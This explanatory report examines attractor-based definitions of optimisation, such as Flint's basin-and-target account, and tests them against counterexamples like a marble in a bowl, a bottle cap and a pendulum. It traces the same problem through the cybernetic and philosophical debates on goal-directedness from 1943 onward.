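# Counterexamples to attractor-based definitions of optimisation

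## Attractors, basins and the definition under test

In computer science, optimisation means finding the input that makes a function as large or as small as possible. Engineers also use the word for improving a factory until it makes more nails for less money. Several people have tried to say what the two uses have in common. In one family of definitions, based only on how a system moves, a system optimises if it goes from a wide range of starting states into a small set of end states and returns there after a disturbance. Such a definition does not refer to minds or intentions, so one can apply it to a computer, a tree or a building site just by watching what happens. Alex Flint gave the best-known version in *The ground of optimization* (2020), an essay on the web forum LessWrong.

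Many systems settle into the same end state from different starting points. A marble dropped into a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, but few people would call it an optimiser. Other things seem to optimise without behaving this way. A program that solves an equation by algebra in one go, for example, has no end state that it works its way back to. People disagree about whether such cases refute the definition, show only that it needs another clause, or show little at all. One form of this dispute goes back to the cybernetics of the 1940s.

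### A marble in a bowl

The vocabulary comes from dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things change over time under fixed rules. A simple example is a marble that can roll only left and right in a round-bottomed bowl. Its position and velocity at any moment determine its future. That pair of numbers is a state of the system, and the set of all possible states is its configuration space (often called "state space"). Rossi, Budzinski and colleagues (2023) use a similar example in *Dynamical properties and mechanisms of metastability*, a ball in a landscape with two wells, where each state is a point (x, v) on a plane, with x for position and v for velocity.

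The configuration space depends on how we describe the system. Adding the marble's temperature, or the position of every atom in the glass, would give a much larger space for the same bowl.

If the marble is released halfway up the side, it rolls down, overshoots the bottom, and climbs a little less far each time until friction has taken all its energy. The sequence of states it passes through is a trajectory. In the plane of position and velocity, this trajectory spirals in to a single point, which represents the marble at rest at the bottom. That point is an attractor, meaning a set of states that nearby trajectories approach and then stay close to. An attractor can contain more than one state. Rossi and colleagues point out that if someone kicks the marble at regular intervals, it may keep repeating the same motion around the well, in which case the attractor is a closed loop of states.

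Without friction, the marble would swing in the bowl for ever. A tap would only make it swing a bit wider or narrower, and no state would attract the others.

The basin of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system ends up in the attractor. The basin is a region of configuration space, where a state includes speed as well as position, so it differs from the bowl, although the two are easy to confuse. A marble that starts at the very bottom of a bowl five centimetres deep, moving at two metres a second, goes over the rim, so its starting state lies outside the basin.

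A perturbation is a change imposed on the system's state while it is running, such as a flick of the finger. The flick moves the marble to a new point in configuration space, and it rolls on from there under the same rules.

Mathematicians have tighter versions of all this. Tyukin, Steur and colleagues (2006), in *Non-uniform Small-gain Theorems for Systems with Unstable Invariant Sets*, give the standard definition of an attracting set. A set A is attracting if

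- it is closed (it contains its own boundary) and invariant, meaning that a trajectory which starts in A never leaves it; and
- it has a neighbourhood V, a region surrounding A with some room to spare on every side, such that every trajectory starting in V stays in V and its distance from A shrinks to zero.

Neither condition restricts the size of A. The whole configuration space trivially satisfies both, because every trajectory starts in it and stays in it. An attractor-based definition of optimisation therefore needs a further condition on size, or every system will count as optimising.

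### Improbable outcomes and a bottle cap

The proposal that Flint set out to improve on had nothing to do with attractors. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measured optimisation by how unlikely its results would be without it. Suppose an agent ranks all the possible outcomes from worst to best, and suppose there are N of them. Look at the outcome that actually came about and count how many outcomes rank at least as high, including that one. Call this number n. Then

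optimisation power = log₂(N / n) bits.

An outcome in the top millionth scores about 20 bits, and one in the top trillionth about 40. If the set of outcomes is infinite, a probability measure over it replaces counting.

The formula alone is far too permissive, because for any result one can invent an agent who wanted exactly that. Yudkowsky knew this, so he required that positing an optimiser with particular preferences shorten the overall description of what happens, and that there be no better description without optimisers. If a coin always comes up heads, saying so is enough, and there is no need to add that the coin wants to. On this account, it is useful to describe a system as optimising when people can disturb it so much that they can no longer predict its intermediate steps, yet can still predict a narrow final outcome. This is close to what Flint proposed twelve years later, but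 Yudkowsky offered it as a test of what an observer knows, whereas Flint wanted a fact about the system.

In 2018 Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, raised the case of a bottle cap. A cap keeps water in its bottle, and the arrangements with all the water inside are a tiny fraction of those the molecules could otherwise take. Suppose a one-litre bottle stands in a sealed cubic metre of space, and each molecule could equally well be anywhere in that space. The chance of finding a given molecule in the bottle is then one in a thousand, which is worth about 10 bits. A litre of water has some 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, so keeping them all in the bottle is worth roughly 3 × 10²⁶ bits. Given a preference for water in bottles, a piece of moulded plastic therefore scores more bits than any chess computer ever could.

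Yudkowsky's restrictions deal with the cap, because "a rigid lid of this shape" describes it well without mentioning optimisation. Filan granted this and offered a second case that is harder to dismiss in this way. A person's liver is complicated and has no short description. Without it the person would die and earn nothing, and almost any change in what it does would lower their bank balance. Yet it seems absurd to say that the liver is optimising the bank balance.

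Both cases are false positives, meaning that a definition includes them although they do not seem to be optimisation (or, in the liver's case, optimisation of the thing in question). A false negative is something that seems to be optimisation but that the definition excludes.

### Flint's definition

Flint wanted to know what a program solving an optimisation problem has in common with a team of people building a house. He begins by treating the builders and bricks as one system and asking where that system tends to go, without dividing it into something that optimises and something that gets optimised.

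The essay states the definition three times, with slight differences. The opening summary describes an optimising system as a physically closed system that tends to end up in "a small set of target configurations" from anywhere in a broad basin, despite perturbations along the way. The introduction describes a physical process that predictably brings "some part of the universe" into a small target set from anywhere in a broad basin, again despite perturbations. The section "Defining optimization" describes a system that tends to evolve towards a configuration in a target set when it starts anywhere in a larger set, and that keeps tending towards the same target set despite perturbations.

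Some of the differences in wording could decide whether a system counts as an optimising system. The first wording requires a closed system, while the second requires only a part of the universe. Two of the wordings require a small target set, but the third requires only one smaller than the basin, so a target set that left out a single state of the basin would qualify. Flint, applying the definition to billiard balls, requires a target set "small relative to the basin of attraction". Most of the examples rely on this reading, which this report calls the size condition. Under the basin-and-target definition, which all the wordings share, an optimising system moves from a broad basin into a smaller target set despite perturbations.

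The first worked example is a few lines of code for finding the square root of two. The program looks for the x that makes (x² − 2)² as small as possible, which happens when x² is exactly 2. It starts from the guess x = 1. On each pass it calculates the slope of that function, 4x(x² − 2), and moves x downhill by a thousandth of the slope:

new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2).

At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004, and the one after that is about 1.008. After roughly 1,300 passes the slope is almost zero and the program stops, with an answer correct to eight decimal places.

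Suppose someone pauses the program halfway through with a debugger, changes the current estimate to 5, and lets the program continue. The slope at 5 is 460, so the next pass moves the estimate to 4.54, the one after that moves it lower, and the program still arrives at the square root of two. Flint rightly finds this unusual, because overwriting a variable that a web server is using to answer a request would probably cause a crash or a wrong answer.

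Flint takes the basin to be every number the variable can hold, but the basin of the code as printed is smaller. If the estimate is overwritten with 0, the slope is zero, so the program stops at once and reports 0. A small negative number sends it to −√2, which makes the function just as small. Overwriting the estimate with 17 also leads to −√2, because the first step overshoots to about −2.5. Beyond about 22.4 in either direction, every step overshoots by more than the last, and the estimates grow until the computer can no longer represent them. These cases don't undermine the definition, because Flint says that every basin has a rim and that a system which passes its own rim "dies". But they do show that we learn little from the phrase "despite perturbations" until someone has determined which perturbations the system can withstand.

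The essay then goes through a series of cases. These are the verdicts, with the sets that Flint chose.

| Case | Basin | Target set | Optimising system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root program | Any value of the current estimate | The estimate equals √2 | Yes |
| People building a house in a sealed chamber | Any arrangement of able builders and usable materials | A house that matches the blueprint | Yes |
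| Tree in a plot of fertile soil | Any arrangement with a viable tree, from a seed upwards | The tree at its full size | Yes |
| Ball in a valley | The ball anywhere in the valley | The ball at the bottom | Yes |
| Billiard balls in motion | None | None | No |
| Satellite in orbit | None | None | No |
| Bottle cap | Water inside the bottle | Water inside the bottle | No |
| The universe | All arrangements of matter and energy | The most disordered arrangements | No, or an "extremely weak" one |

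The bottle cap was a problem for the older approach, and Flint rules it out by comparing the second and third columns. The water starts and stays inside the bottle, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and nothing has moved from a broad region into a narrow one. The same is true of a rock on a beach that remains a rock. Flint's second reason is that the cap does nothing to bring back a molecule that someone takes out of the bottle, but he observes that this is equivalent to the first. If stray molecules did return, the states with a molecule outside would belong to the basin, and the basin would be larger than the target.

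That seems right for an ordinary cap, but it depends on drawing the basin where Flint draws it. The answer would be different for a cap that let molecules in but never out.

Flint treats the liver differently. A person trying to make money, taken together with the economy around them, is an optimising system, since people get round many obstacles to earning. Flint declines to ask whether the liver is the part that does the optimising, which would be like asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. This removes the false positive, but it leaves unanswered which part of a system is the optimiser, a question people often have good reason to ask.

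### One push, many pushes and a change to the bowl

How much of this is new? Not much, according to Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed the essay for the *2020 Review*, LessWrong's retrospective on that year's posts. Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, held that the definition is simply the standard notion of an attractor, and that the clause about perturbations is redundant. (Kosoy also thought that it leaves out what is distinctive of agents, namely learning.)

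Flint had already made most of the first point. He writes in the essay's introduction that dynamical systems theory knows these systems as systems with attractors. He was unsure whether the theory covers attractors that act along only some of a system's dimensions, and Kosoy replied that this is completely standard. The one real addition is that the textbook definition does not require an attracting set to be small, which matters because the size condition ruled out the bottle cap.

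The redundancy claim is that the words "despite perturbations" add nothing to the definition. Under the first half of the definition, the system reaches the target set from any state in the basin. A perturbation moves the system to another state. If that state is in the basin, the first half already guarantees that the system will reach the target set from there. If it is outside the basin, the definition guarantees nothing.

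This is correct for a single push, provided that the description of the state includes everything that affects what happens next. After a flick, a marble's motion depends only on its position and speed, and that pair of numbers is either in the basin or outside it. The same reasoning covers any finite number of pushes, as long as each one leaves the marble in the basin and the marble has enough time to settle after the last one.

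One cannot work out how the system will respond to many pushes from how it responds to a single push. In the five-centimetre bowl, a flick of 0.6 metres a second at the bottom will not get the marble to the rim. But if the marble gets a second flick of the same size as it comes back through the bottom, in the direction it is then moving, it reaches nearly 1.2 metres a second and leaves the bowl.

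The argument fails if the pushes never stop, because there is no last push to start counting from. Rossi and colleagues imagine a small demon that keeps kicking the ball in random directions with random strength. The landscape is unchanged and the ball still tends to roll downhill, but it never comes to rest. Eventually a run of kicks carries it over the hill and into the other well. This takes longer on average when the kicks are lighter, so the ball may spend a very long time near the bottom of one well without ever settling there.

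Meyer, Hoyer-Leitzel and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics*, illustrate the problem with a numerical model of a fishery. Without fishing, the stock settles at 100 kilotonnes unless it falls below 20, when it dies out. The attractor is therefore 80 kilotonnes from the edge of its basin. If a fleet takes 12 kilotonnes every three months, the stock never returns to 100 but settles into a cycle between about 73 and 85. If the fleet instead takes 40 kilotonnes every ten months, the stock collapses, even though the yearly catch is still 48 kilotonnes and a single catch of 40 is only half the distance from the attractor to the edge.

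Even under the gentler harvest, the stock is less safe than the basin suggests. If something else, perhaps a disease, kills 35 kilotonnes, the stock drops below 54 kilotonnes and then falls to zero if the harvest continues, even though 54 is well inside the basin in the undisturbed model.

The same paper compares two fish populations, and this comparison bears most directly on Kosoy's claim. Both populations settle at 100 and die out below 20, so they have the same attractor and the same basin. They also recover at the same rate from very small losses. But one grows faster than the other at every size between 20 and 100, so it survives some harvests that the other does not. The attractor and its basin therefore do not determine how a system fares under repeated disturbance. If "despite perturbations" means repeated perturbations, the clause is not redundant and sets a fairly demanding condition.

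The clause can also matter for a technical reason, even for one push. The standard definition of an attracting set requires a neighbourhood, so that trajectories starting close enough to the set on any side converge to it. Tyukin and colleagues also describe a weaker notion, due to the mathematician John Milnor, which requires only that trajectories converge from some set of starting states of more than zero size. An example is a marble creeping through treacle down a slope that levels off at the lip of a ledge. From anywhere above, the marble slows down and approaches the lip, but the slightest nudge past the lip makes it fall. The lip attracts a whole region of states, yet no forward push is small enough to be safe. Without its last clause, Flint's definition would include this case, since the marble does move from a larger set of states to a smaller one, but the clause excludes it. Kosoy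 could fairly answer that the ordinary notion of an attractor already excludes it, in which case the clause is one way of specifying that the ordinary notion is meant.

So far every disturbance has moved the marble without changing the bowl, but a disturbance can also change the bowl's shape. Ecologists distinguish the two, and *Alternative stable states in ecology* (Beisner and colleagues, 2003) illustrates the difference with a ball in a cup. A change in the variables, such as the number of animals, moves the ball, while a change in the parameters, such as birth or death rates, alters the shape of the surface and may change the number and position of its resting places. A basin belongs to one particular surface, so knowing it doesn't tell us what will happen on a different one.

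Editing the square-root program without touching its estimate can destroy its tendency to converge on √2 or give that tendency a different target. If the step size is changed from 0.001 to 0.2, the estimate jumps about without settling on √2. If the constant 2 in the slope calculation is changed to 3, the program converges on √3 as reliably as it did on √2. Flint calls this second possibility retargetability when a microscopic change is enough to bring it about.

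Flint would probably not accept that these edits are a separate kind of disturbance. Flint's essay defines the system as the entire physical computer, down to its atoms, including those that hold the code. Editing the code then just moves the system to another point in a much larger configuration space, and Kosoy's argument applies again, because the computer with the edited code is either in the basin or not. This is consistent, but the difficulty now lies in describing the basin. The program tolerates most changes to one variable and hardly any to its code, and the word "basin" does not convey that difference. Flint has a separate measure for it, called robustness, which is how many dimensions the system can be disturbed along, and by how much, before it loses its tendency to evolve towards the target. For example, a self-driving car may cope with being moved elsewhere on the road, but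 not with a change to the memory that holds its software.

Kosoy is therefore right about the clause as most people would first read it. On the other readings, the clause adds something to the definition, but only once someone has specified which disturbances count and whether they ever stop. Meyer and colleagues note that ecologists had the same problem with the word "resilience" and learned to ask "resilience of what" and "resilience to what". The basin-and-target definition specifies the first but not the second.

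### What a counterexample can do

A definition of the form "a system optimises if and only if it meets such-and-such conditions" combines two claims: everything that meets the conditions optimises, and everything that optimises meets the conditions. A false positive counts against the first claim and a false negative against the second. Either kind of counterexample depends on a fact or calculation and on a judgement that people make without consulting the definition. For the marble in a bowl, the fact is that it goes to the bottom from all over the bowl, and the judgement is that it isn't optimising anything. If either is wrong, the counterexample fails. In replying about the bottle cap, Flint disputes the factual part, arguing that the cap never met the conditions.

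When both parts hold up, a defender of the definition has three ways to respond.

One natural response to a counterexample is to add a condition that excludes it, but the new condition may also exclude cases that everyone wanted to keep. For example, requiring an optimising system to contain a separate part that does the steering excludes the marble. It also excludes the tree, which Flint counts as an optimising system while denying that any part of it is in charge. Each new condition must therefore give the right answer on all the old cases as well as the one that prompted it.

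The defender can also accept the odd verdict. Perhaps the marble does optimise a little, and the feeling that it doesn't is a prejudice in favour of brains and machinery. People have given up stronger intuitions for the sake of a good theory. But the theory has to be good enough to justify this, and each odd verdict makes acceptance harder to justify. If the marble and every cooling cup of tea count as optimising, saying that a system optimises may no longer be very informative.

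A defender can also reply that the definition was never meant to match ordinary usage. In physics, someone who stands still for an hour holding a heavy suitcase does no work on it, and this is no objection to physics, because a technical term only has to be useful. This reply is harder to make on Flint's behalf. Flint asks what identifies an algorithm as an optimisation algorithm, and argues that systems with the basin-and-target property are the ones "we should rightly call" optimising systems, which sounds like a claim about getting an existing idea right. A technical term must also serve the purpose it was introduced for. Flint singles out optimising systems for study because of "their potential to reshape the world", and a marble in a bowl has no such potential.

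## 1943 to 1977: goal-seeking defined as return to a state, and the pendulum objection

Flint's question about optimisation is related to an older one about what makes behaviour goal-directed. A cat stalking a bird seems to be after something, and a stone rolling downhill does not. From the 1940s onwards, engineers, biologists and philosophers tried to state the difference without mentioning minds. Most of them chose the same features that Flint later would: the cat can begin from many places, and it gets back on course if something diverts it. Their definitions had the same problem as Flint's, because a pendulum also does both. A "goal state" in their sense plays the role of Flint's target set, though it need not be the largest or smallest value of anything.

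### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to make "purpose" a usable scientific term. Their essay helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to Wiener and Bigelow's war work on a device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

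The essay describes an object only from outside, by what affects it and what it does to its surroundings. Behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as heading for a final condition, in which the object stands in some definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. By this definition, a torpedo that homes in on a ship behaves purposefully, but a clock does not, however well made, because its movement has no final condition.

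Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under negative feedback, where the gap between the present state and the goal controls what the object does next. Such feedback doesn't guarantee that the object reaches its goal. A machine that chases a light may overshoot, get a stronger signal to turn back, and overshoot by more each time until it misses the light altogether. (Flint's square-root program does something similar if its first estimate is too far from the root.) Patients with a damaged cerebellum show the same pattern when they bring a glass of water to the mouth and their hand swings more and more widely.

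A snake striking at a frog is a harder case. The strike is probably too quick for a signal to travel from eye to brain to muscles in time to change it. Rosenblueth and colleagues still call it purposeful, since the frog's position directed the strike before it began, but class it as purpose without feedback. A definition that requires recovery from perturbations would exclude it, because the snake misses if something knocks its head aside in mid-strike.

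The 1943 scheme excludes the pendulum through a rule about energy, not feedback. Only active behaviour can be purposeful, and behaviour is active only if the object itself supplies the energy for it. A pendulum swings back with the energy that someone's push gave it, so its behaviour is passive and cannot be purposeful. But the essay's own example of passive behaviour is a bird's soaring flight, which uses the energy of the air. By the same rule, a vulture gliding down to a carcass would not be behaving purposefully. The definitions that followed had no such rule about energy, so the pendulum was again a counterexample.

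### Matched responses, many routes and every equilibrium

Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) replaced feedback with a relation called directive correlation. When an anti-aircraft gun tracks a plane, the plane's course at one moment affects both where the plane will be later and where the gun will point. Most combinations of position and aim result in a miss. If the tracking gear matches the aim to the position so that the shot hits, and would do so for any of a range of courses, then the aim is directively correlated with the position, and the hit is the goal. Directive correlation doesn't require a correction after the gun has fired, so it can cover the snake as well as the torpedo.

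R. B. Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), concentrated on plasticity, the ability to reach one end by many routes. He defined the variancy of a system in a given initial state as the set of all outside conditions under which it would reach the goal. Behaviour is plastic if the variancy has more than one member, which is an easy condition to meet. The variancy resembles a basin of attraction, except that it varies the surroundings and holds the starting state fixed. Braithwaite also thought that explaining behaviour by its goal is most useful when people have learned the variancy from experience and could not have calculated it from causal laws. Yudkowsky's later test, in which an observer can predict the outcome but not the steps, rests on a similar idea.

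W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist who became a leading cyberneticist, accepted that a pendulum counts as goal-seeking. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he observed that a pendulum displaced to the right develops a force to the left, and vice versa, so that every disturbance meets a matching response. Someone in the Middle Ages might have said that the pendulum seeks the centre. Ashby saw no harm in this, provided that "seeks" carries no metaphysics, and was willing to describe any stable system as goal-seeking.

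Ashby's "Principles of the Self-Organizing System" (1962) goes further, arguing that a system with fixed laws that runs to an equilibrium goes from a larger number of states to a smaller one. Ashby called this selection, because the system leaves some states and stays in others. This is the size condition, nearly sixty years before Flint, and any system that settles down meets it. In one of Ashby's examples, a computer's memory is full of random digits. The machine repeatedly picks two digits, multiplies them, and replaces the first of the two with the last digit of the product. An odd number times an odd number is odd, but a product with any even factor is even, so the even digits spread. Zero times anything is zero, so zeros eventually replace the other even digits, although the rules contain no instruction to produce zeros.

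Ashby could call every equilibrium goal-seeking without treating a brain like a pendulum, because he had a separate concept, ultrastability, for the interesting cases. Much of his 1952 book is about ultrastability, which he demonstrated with the homeostat, a machine with four linked magnets. If a magnet swung too far from the centre, a switch changed the machine's wiring more or less at random, and it kept doing so until all four magnets settled. By contrast, when a bowl warps and its marble rolls out, nothing reshapes the bowl so that the marble settles again.

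### The empty mouse-hole

Israel Scheffler's "Thoughts on Teleology" (1959) attacked these definitions with a false negative, a cat crouching in front of an empty mouse-hole. The cat is plainly waiting for a mouse, but the definitions don't count its behaviour as goal-seeking. The 1943 definition makes the goal a relation between the cat and some other object, and here that object is missing. Braithwaite's version requires several routes to the goal, and here no route leads to a mouse.

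One can reply that cats that crouch like this do catch mice when there are mice to catch. The tendency is real, and this cat has started outside the basin, like the marble that leaves the bowl too fast to return. That seems a fair answer for the cat, but it fails for an alchemist looking for the philosopher's stone. That search cannot succeed under any conditions, so the basin is empty. We understand what the alchemist is doing because we know what the alchemist has in mind, and this family of definitions was meant to identify goal-seeking without referring to anyone's mind.

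### Nagel's independence condition

In *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992), Bedau named the false positives "the equilibrium problem". Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science at Columbia University, made the most thorough attempt to solve it in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and in two 1977 lectures, later reprinted in *Teleology Revisited*.

Nagel accepted that goal-directed behaviour is plastic and added that it is persistent, meaning that the system adjusts, within limits, to whatever threatens to keep it from the goal. But Nagel saw that nearly every process that restores an equilibrium is plastic and persistent. Nagel thought that counting them all as goal-directed, as Ashby had, would make the concept superfluous because it would have nothing to distinguish. Bedau adds that a thermostat that jammed and held a house at 35 °C would then have 35 °C as its goal, so we could not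 say it was malfunctioning.

Nagel's remedy was to add a third requirement, that the variables governing the behaviour be independent of one another. Within certain limits, any value of one variable at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others at that moment. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, traces this remedy to Sommerhoff and calls it "somewhat obscure". Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, says that Nagel had not discussed the problem in 1961, but Bedau cites pages of Nagel's 1961 book for it.

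The simple pendulum fails because, for a given bob in a given place, the displacement determines the restoring force. If a one-kilogram bob is ten degrees from the vertical, gravity pulls it back along its arc with a force of about 1.7 newtons. At twenty degrees the force is about 3.4 newtons. The marble fails for the same reason.

Body temperature regulation is supposed to meet Nagel's condition that the variables be independent. A cold person shivers, which produces heat, but no law of physics connects a particular blood temperature with a particular amount of shivering. Someone under a general anaesthetic can cool well below the temperature at which they would normally shiver without doing so, and someone at the onset of a fever shivers at 37 °C, when a healthy person would not. Nagel's own example was the water content of the blood, which stays near 90 per cent because the kidneys remove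 water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, each at a rate that can vary. Suppes's *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited and Other Essays* states the condition with the qualification that the variables need be independent only over their normal range.

The independence condition has an obvious problem, because a working regulator's response depends on the disturbance. The colder a healthy person gets, the more they shiver, up to a point, which is why their temperature recovers. Andrew Woodfield had criticised the condition in *Teleology* (1976), and Nagel replied in 1977 with the example of the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that a steam engine spins. As the engine speeds up, the arms fly outwards and close the steam valve, which slows the engine down. When the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. The laws of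 nature alone don't connect the two, so the dependence comes from how someone has joined the parts. The revised condition requires the disturbing and restoring variables to be independent *apart from* any dependence that the system itself brings about.

### A thermostat and a chemical buffer

A thermostat meets the revised condition but not the original. While the thermostat is connected, a room at 15 °C means the furnace is on, so the room's temperature and the furnace's state are not independent. With the wire cut, the room can be at 15 °C with the furnace on or off.

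A room with no thermostat can also return to its temperature after a disturbance. Suppose its heater always gives out 1,000 watts, and its walls lose 50 watts for every degree by which the room is warmer than the air outside, which is at 0 °C. The room settles at 20 °C. If someone opens a window until the room cools to 15 °C and then closes it, the room loses only 750 watts, so it warms up to 20 °C again. But its rate of heat loss depends on its temperature as directly as a pendulum's restoring force depends on its displacement, so Nagel's condition correctly distinguishes this room from the one with a thermostat. The rooms also differ when the air outside drops to −10 °C. The room with the constant heater cools to 10 °C, while the thermostat keeps the other at 20 °C if its furnace can supply 1,500 watts.

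A chemical buffer is a solution that resists changes in acidity. A litre of water with a tenth of a mole each of acetic acid and acetate has a pH of about 4.76. If someone adds a hundredth of a mole of strong acid, the acetate takes up nearly all the extra hydrogen ions and the pH settles at about 4.67. The same amount of acid would take a litre of pure water from pH 7 to pH 2. The buffer doesn't return to exactly 4.76, so it counts as persistent only if the target set is a narrow band of pH, and only until the acetate runs out.

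The buffer fails the original condition, and few people would object. Once the mixture has settled, the ratio of acetic acid to acetate fixes the concentration of hydrogen ions by the law of chemical equilibrium. But the buffer passes the revised condition, because when the acetate is in a separate flask, any acidity in the beaker is compatible with any amount of acetate in the flask. Someone has to combine the two, just as someone has to connect the governor to the engine. Nagel might answer that chemical equilibrium is a law of nature and the governor's linkage is not. But the law applies only once the chemicals are mixed, and a connected governor obeys the laws of mechanics just as strictly.

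### Bedau's pendulums

Bedau made the same kind of objection with a marble. Nagel had not said exactly which variables must be independent, so Bedau looked for a counterexample to each possible reading and to a related proposal by the philosopher Robert Van Gulick (the last row below).

| Requirement | Case against it |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables | A bob on a rubber band whose length varies with the air temperature meets it |
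| At least two independent restoring forces | A steel bob swinging above a magnet meets it |
| At least two independent restoring forces that are also coordinated | The kidneys and muscles fail it, since each responds only to the blood |
| Disturbing variables independent of restoring variables | Regulators that work fail it |
| Disturbing variables independent of restoring variables, apart from any dependence the system brings about | A marble in a bowl meets it |
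| No simple and direct causal link between disturbance and restoration | A sufficiently elaborate pendulum meets it |

The marble is a counterexample to Nagel's revised condition because its return depends on the bowl. In a flatter bowl, the restoring force two centimetres from the centre is weaker. Displacement therefore fixes the force only for a given bowl, just as engine speed fixes the spread of a governor's arms only for a given linkage. Shattering the bowl would also show the dependence, since displacing the marble would no longer produce a force that brings it back. Nagel could reply that an unhitched governor still has arms that can take any position, whereas a broken bowl has no restoring force left to vary. The flatter bowl avoids that reply, so Bedau's objection survives, and the distinction between what laws do and what arrangements do seems too blurred to support the definition.

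In the last row, Bedau hangs one pendulum from the bob of another, puts an electromagnet beneath them, and lets traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge control the temperature of a rubber band. These additions make the causal story long and roundabout, but they don't make the contraption any more goal-directed. This is a reason to doubt any proposal that denies the marble is goal-directed only because it is too simple.

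Suppes quotes a 1961 passage in which Nagel leaves open whether the line between goal-directed and other systems always has "an identifiable objective basis". In the 1977 discussion, Nagel accepted that a pendulum might well have counted as goal-directed before Newton, when people thought that falling bodies were heading for their natural place. He also accepted that the governor would stop counting as goal-directed if the relation between the engine's speed and the governor's arms were among the laws of nature. This is a large concession, because it makes goal-directedness depend on what people already know, whereas Flint wanted a property that a system has whatever anyone knows about it.

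The biologist Ernst Mayr instead required a goal-directed process to have an internal program guiding it, usually a genetic one. This requirement excludes the marble. Nagel objected that the knee-jerk reflex follows a program but has no goal, and that we judge whether something has a goal by watching it, without seeing any program. Okasha rightly finds the second objection weak, because how we recognise a goal-directed process is a separate question from what makes it goal-directed. Okasha also questions Nagel and Mayr's shared assumption that, apart from a few awkward cases, we already know which processes are goal-directed and can test definitions against them. If people merely project goals onto nature, a counterexample like the marble may mostly reflect how we describe things.

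Bedau kept the intuition about the marble but gave up on conditions of this kind. In Bedau's view, the marble isn't goal-directed because its return to the bottom is no good to anyone or anything. If an animal had an organ of balance made of a marble-like object in a bowl-like cavity, the marble would roll exactly as before, but it would be part of a goal-directed system because its rolling would help the animal stay upright. The proposal still counts trees as goal-directed, because Bedau thinks that plants have interests of their own and can be better or worse off. It excludes the whirlpool in an emptying bath, which needs water to keep going but isn't better off for having it. One could object that the animal has the goal and the marble is just a component. Bedau replies that size and complexity can't make the difference, since a solar system may also contain simple equilibrium systems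 without there being any goal. Still, anyone who adopts this solution gives up what made definitions like Flint's attractive, which is that watching how a system moves settles whether it counts.

### The ball as a minimal case

Daniel McShea, a biologist, and Gunnar Babcock, a philosopher, have revived the view that plasticity and persistence are the marks of goal-directedness, and they count a ball in a bowl as goal-directed. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock 2024) explains both features by what it calls a field, a large structure that surrounds a smaller thing and guides it. A bacterium swims up a gradient of food, and a torpedo follows the sound that spreads from a ship. Because the field is present wherever the bacterium or torpedo strays, it can redirect them from there. A watch that takes its time from a phone likewise corrects itself, while a mechanical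 watch that runs slow stays slow until someone resets it.

Gravity is the field that guides the ball, so the ball is goal-directed "to some degree". A hurricane also counts, because it forms and restores itself within a mass of rising warm air. The degree depends on the number of nested levels of structure and the number of such hierarchies operating in parallel. The ball has a single level, whereas a dung beetle, which keeps to a straight line by the light of the Milky Way, has many, along with separate systems for finding dung, avoiding obstacles and regulating its body.

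Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, says that the ball is "just barely" teleological and a falling rock even less so, since a rock has almost no capacity to leave its path and come back. Babcock thinks people resist this because we understand gravity too well. If someone discovered a law that predicted the movements of microbes almost perfectly, the microbes would look more mechanical, but they would behave as before, and Babcock sees no reason to say that they had never been seeking food. Nagel had used the history of physics to suggest that the classification depends on our knowledge. Babcock concludes that the pendulum's status cannot have changed when Newton published, which is the better conclusion for anyone who wants the classification to be a fact about the system.

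Others still define goals by attractors but add a condition that the system must meet. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, treat goals as temporary attractors in an organism's interaction with its surroundings, and ground them in how the organism maintains itself. This excludes a ball in a bowl, which does nothing to maintain itself. Babcock argues against an earlier theory of this type that hurricanes maintain themselves slightly, so self-maintenance does not limit goals to living things either.

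Saying that goal-directedness comes in degrees answers Nagel's worry that the concept is superfluous only if the degrees can be measured. Field theorists have proposed two measures. Babcock's, from 2023, is how far a thing can stray and still return, while the 2024 paper's is the number of levels and parallel systems. The two can give different results. A marble in a wide bowl can stray further than one in a narrow bowl, so it is more goal-directed by the first measure, but it has no more levels. Conversely, if each pendulum added to Bedau's tower of pendulums counts as a new level, the tower becomes more goal-directed by the second measure as it grows, although it gets no better at returning to rest.

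## 2020: the ball in the valley is admitted as a weak case

*The ground of optimization* counts a ball rolling in a valley as an optimising system, but one with only "a weak degree of optimization". Like Ashby with the pendulum, Flint then needs another way to distinguish a ball from a brain, and so grades systems by how many kinds of disturbance they survive. If the grading works, including the ball as a weak case does little harm to the definition.

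### Why the ball settles

Flint's description of the ball doesn't mention friction, but the verdict depends on it.

Let x be the ball's distance from the lowest point of a smooth bowl, and v its velocity. For small distances, the force pushing the ball back is very nearly −kx, where k is larger for a steeper bowl. Suppose that drag also slows the ball with a force −cv. For a ball of mass m, Newton's second law then gives

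m x″ + c x′ + k x = 0,

where x′ is the velocity v and x″ is the acceleration. The ball's energy is ½mv² + ½kx², where the first part comes from its motion and the second from its height. The energy changes at the rate v(mx″ + kx), and according to the equation of motion the bracket equals −cv. So

rate of change of energy = −cv².

The ball therefore loses energy whenever it moves. The bottom is the only place where it can stay still, so it ends up there.

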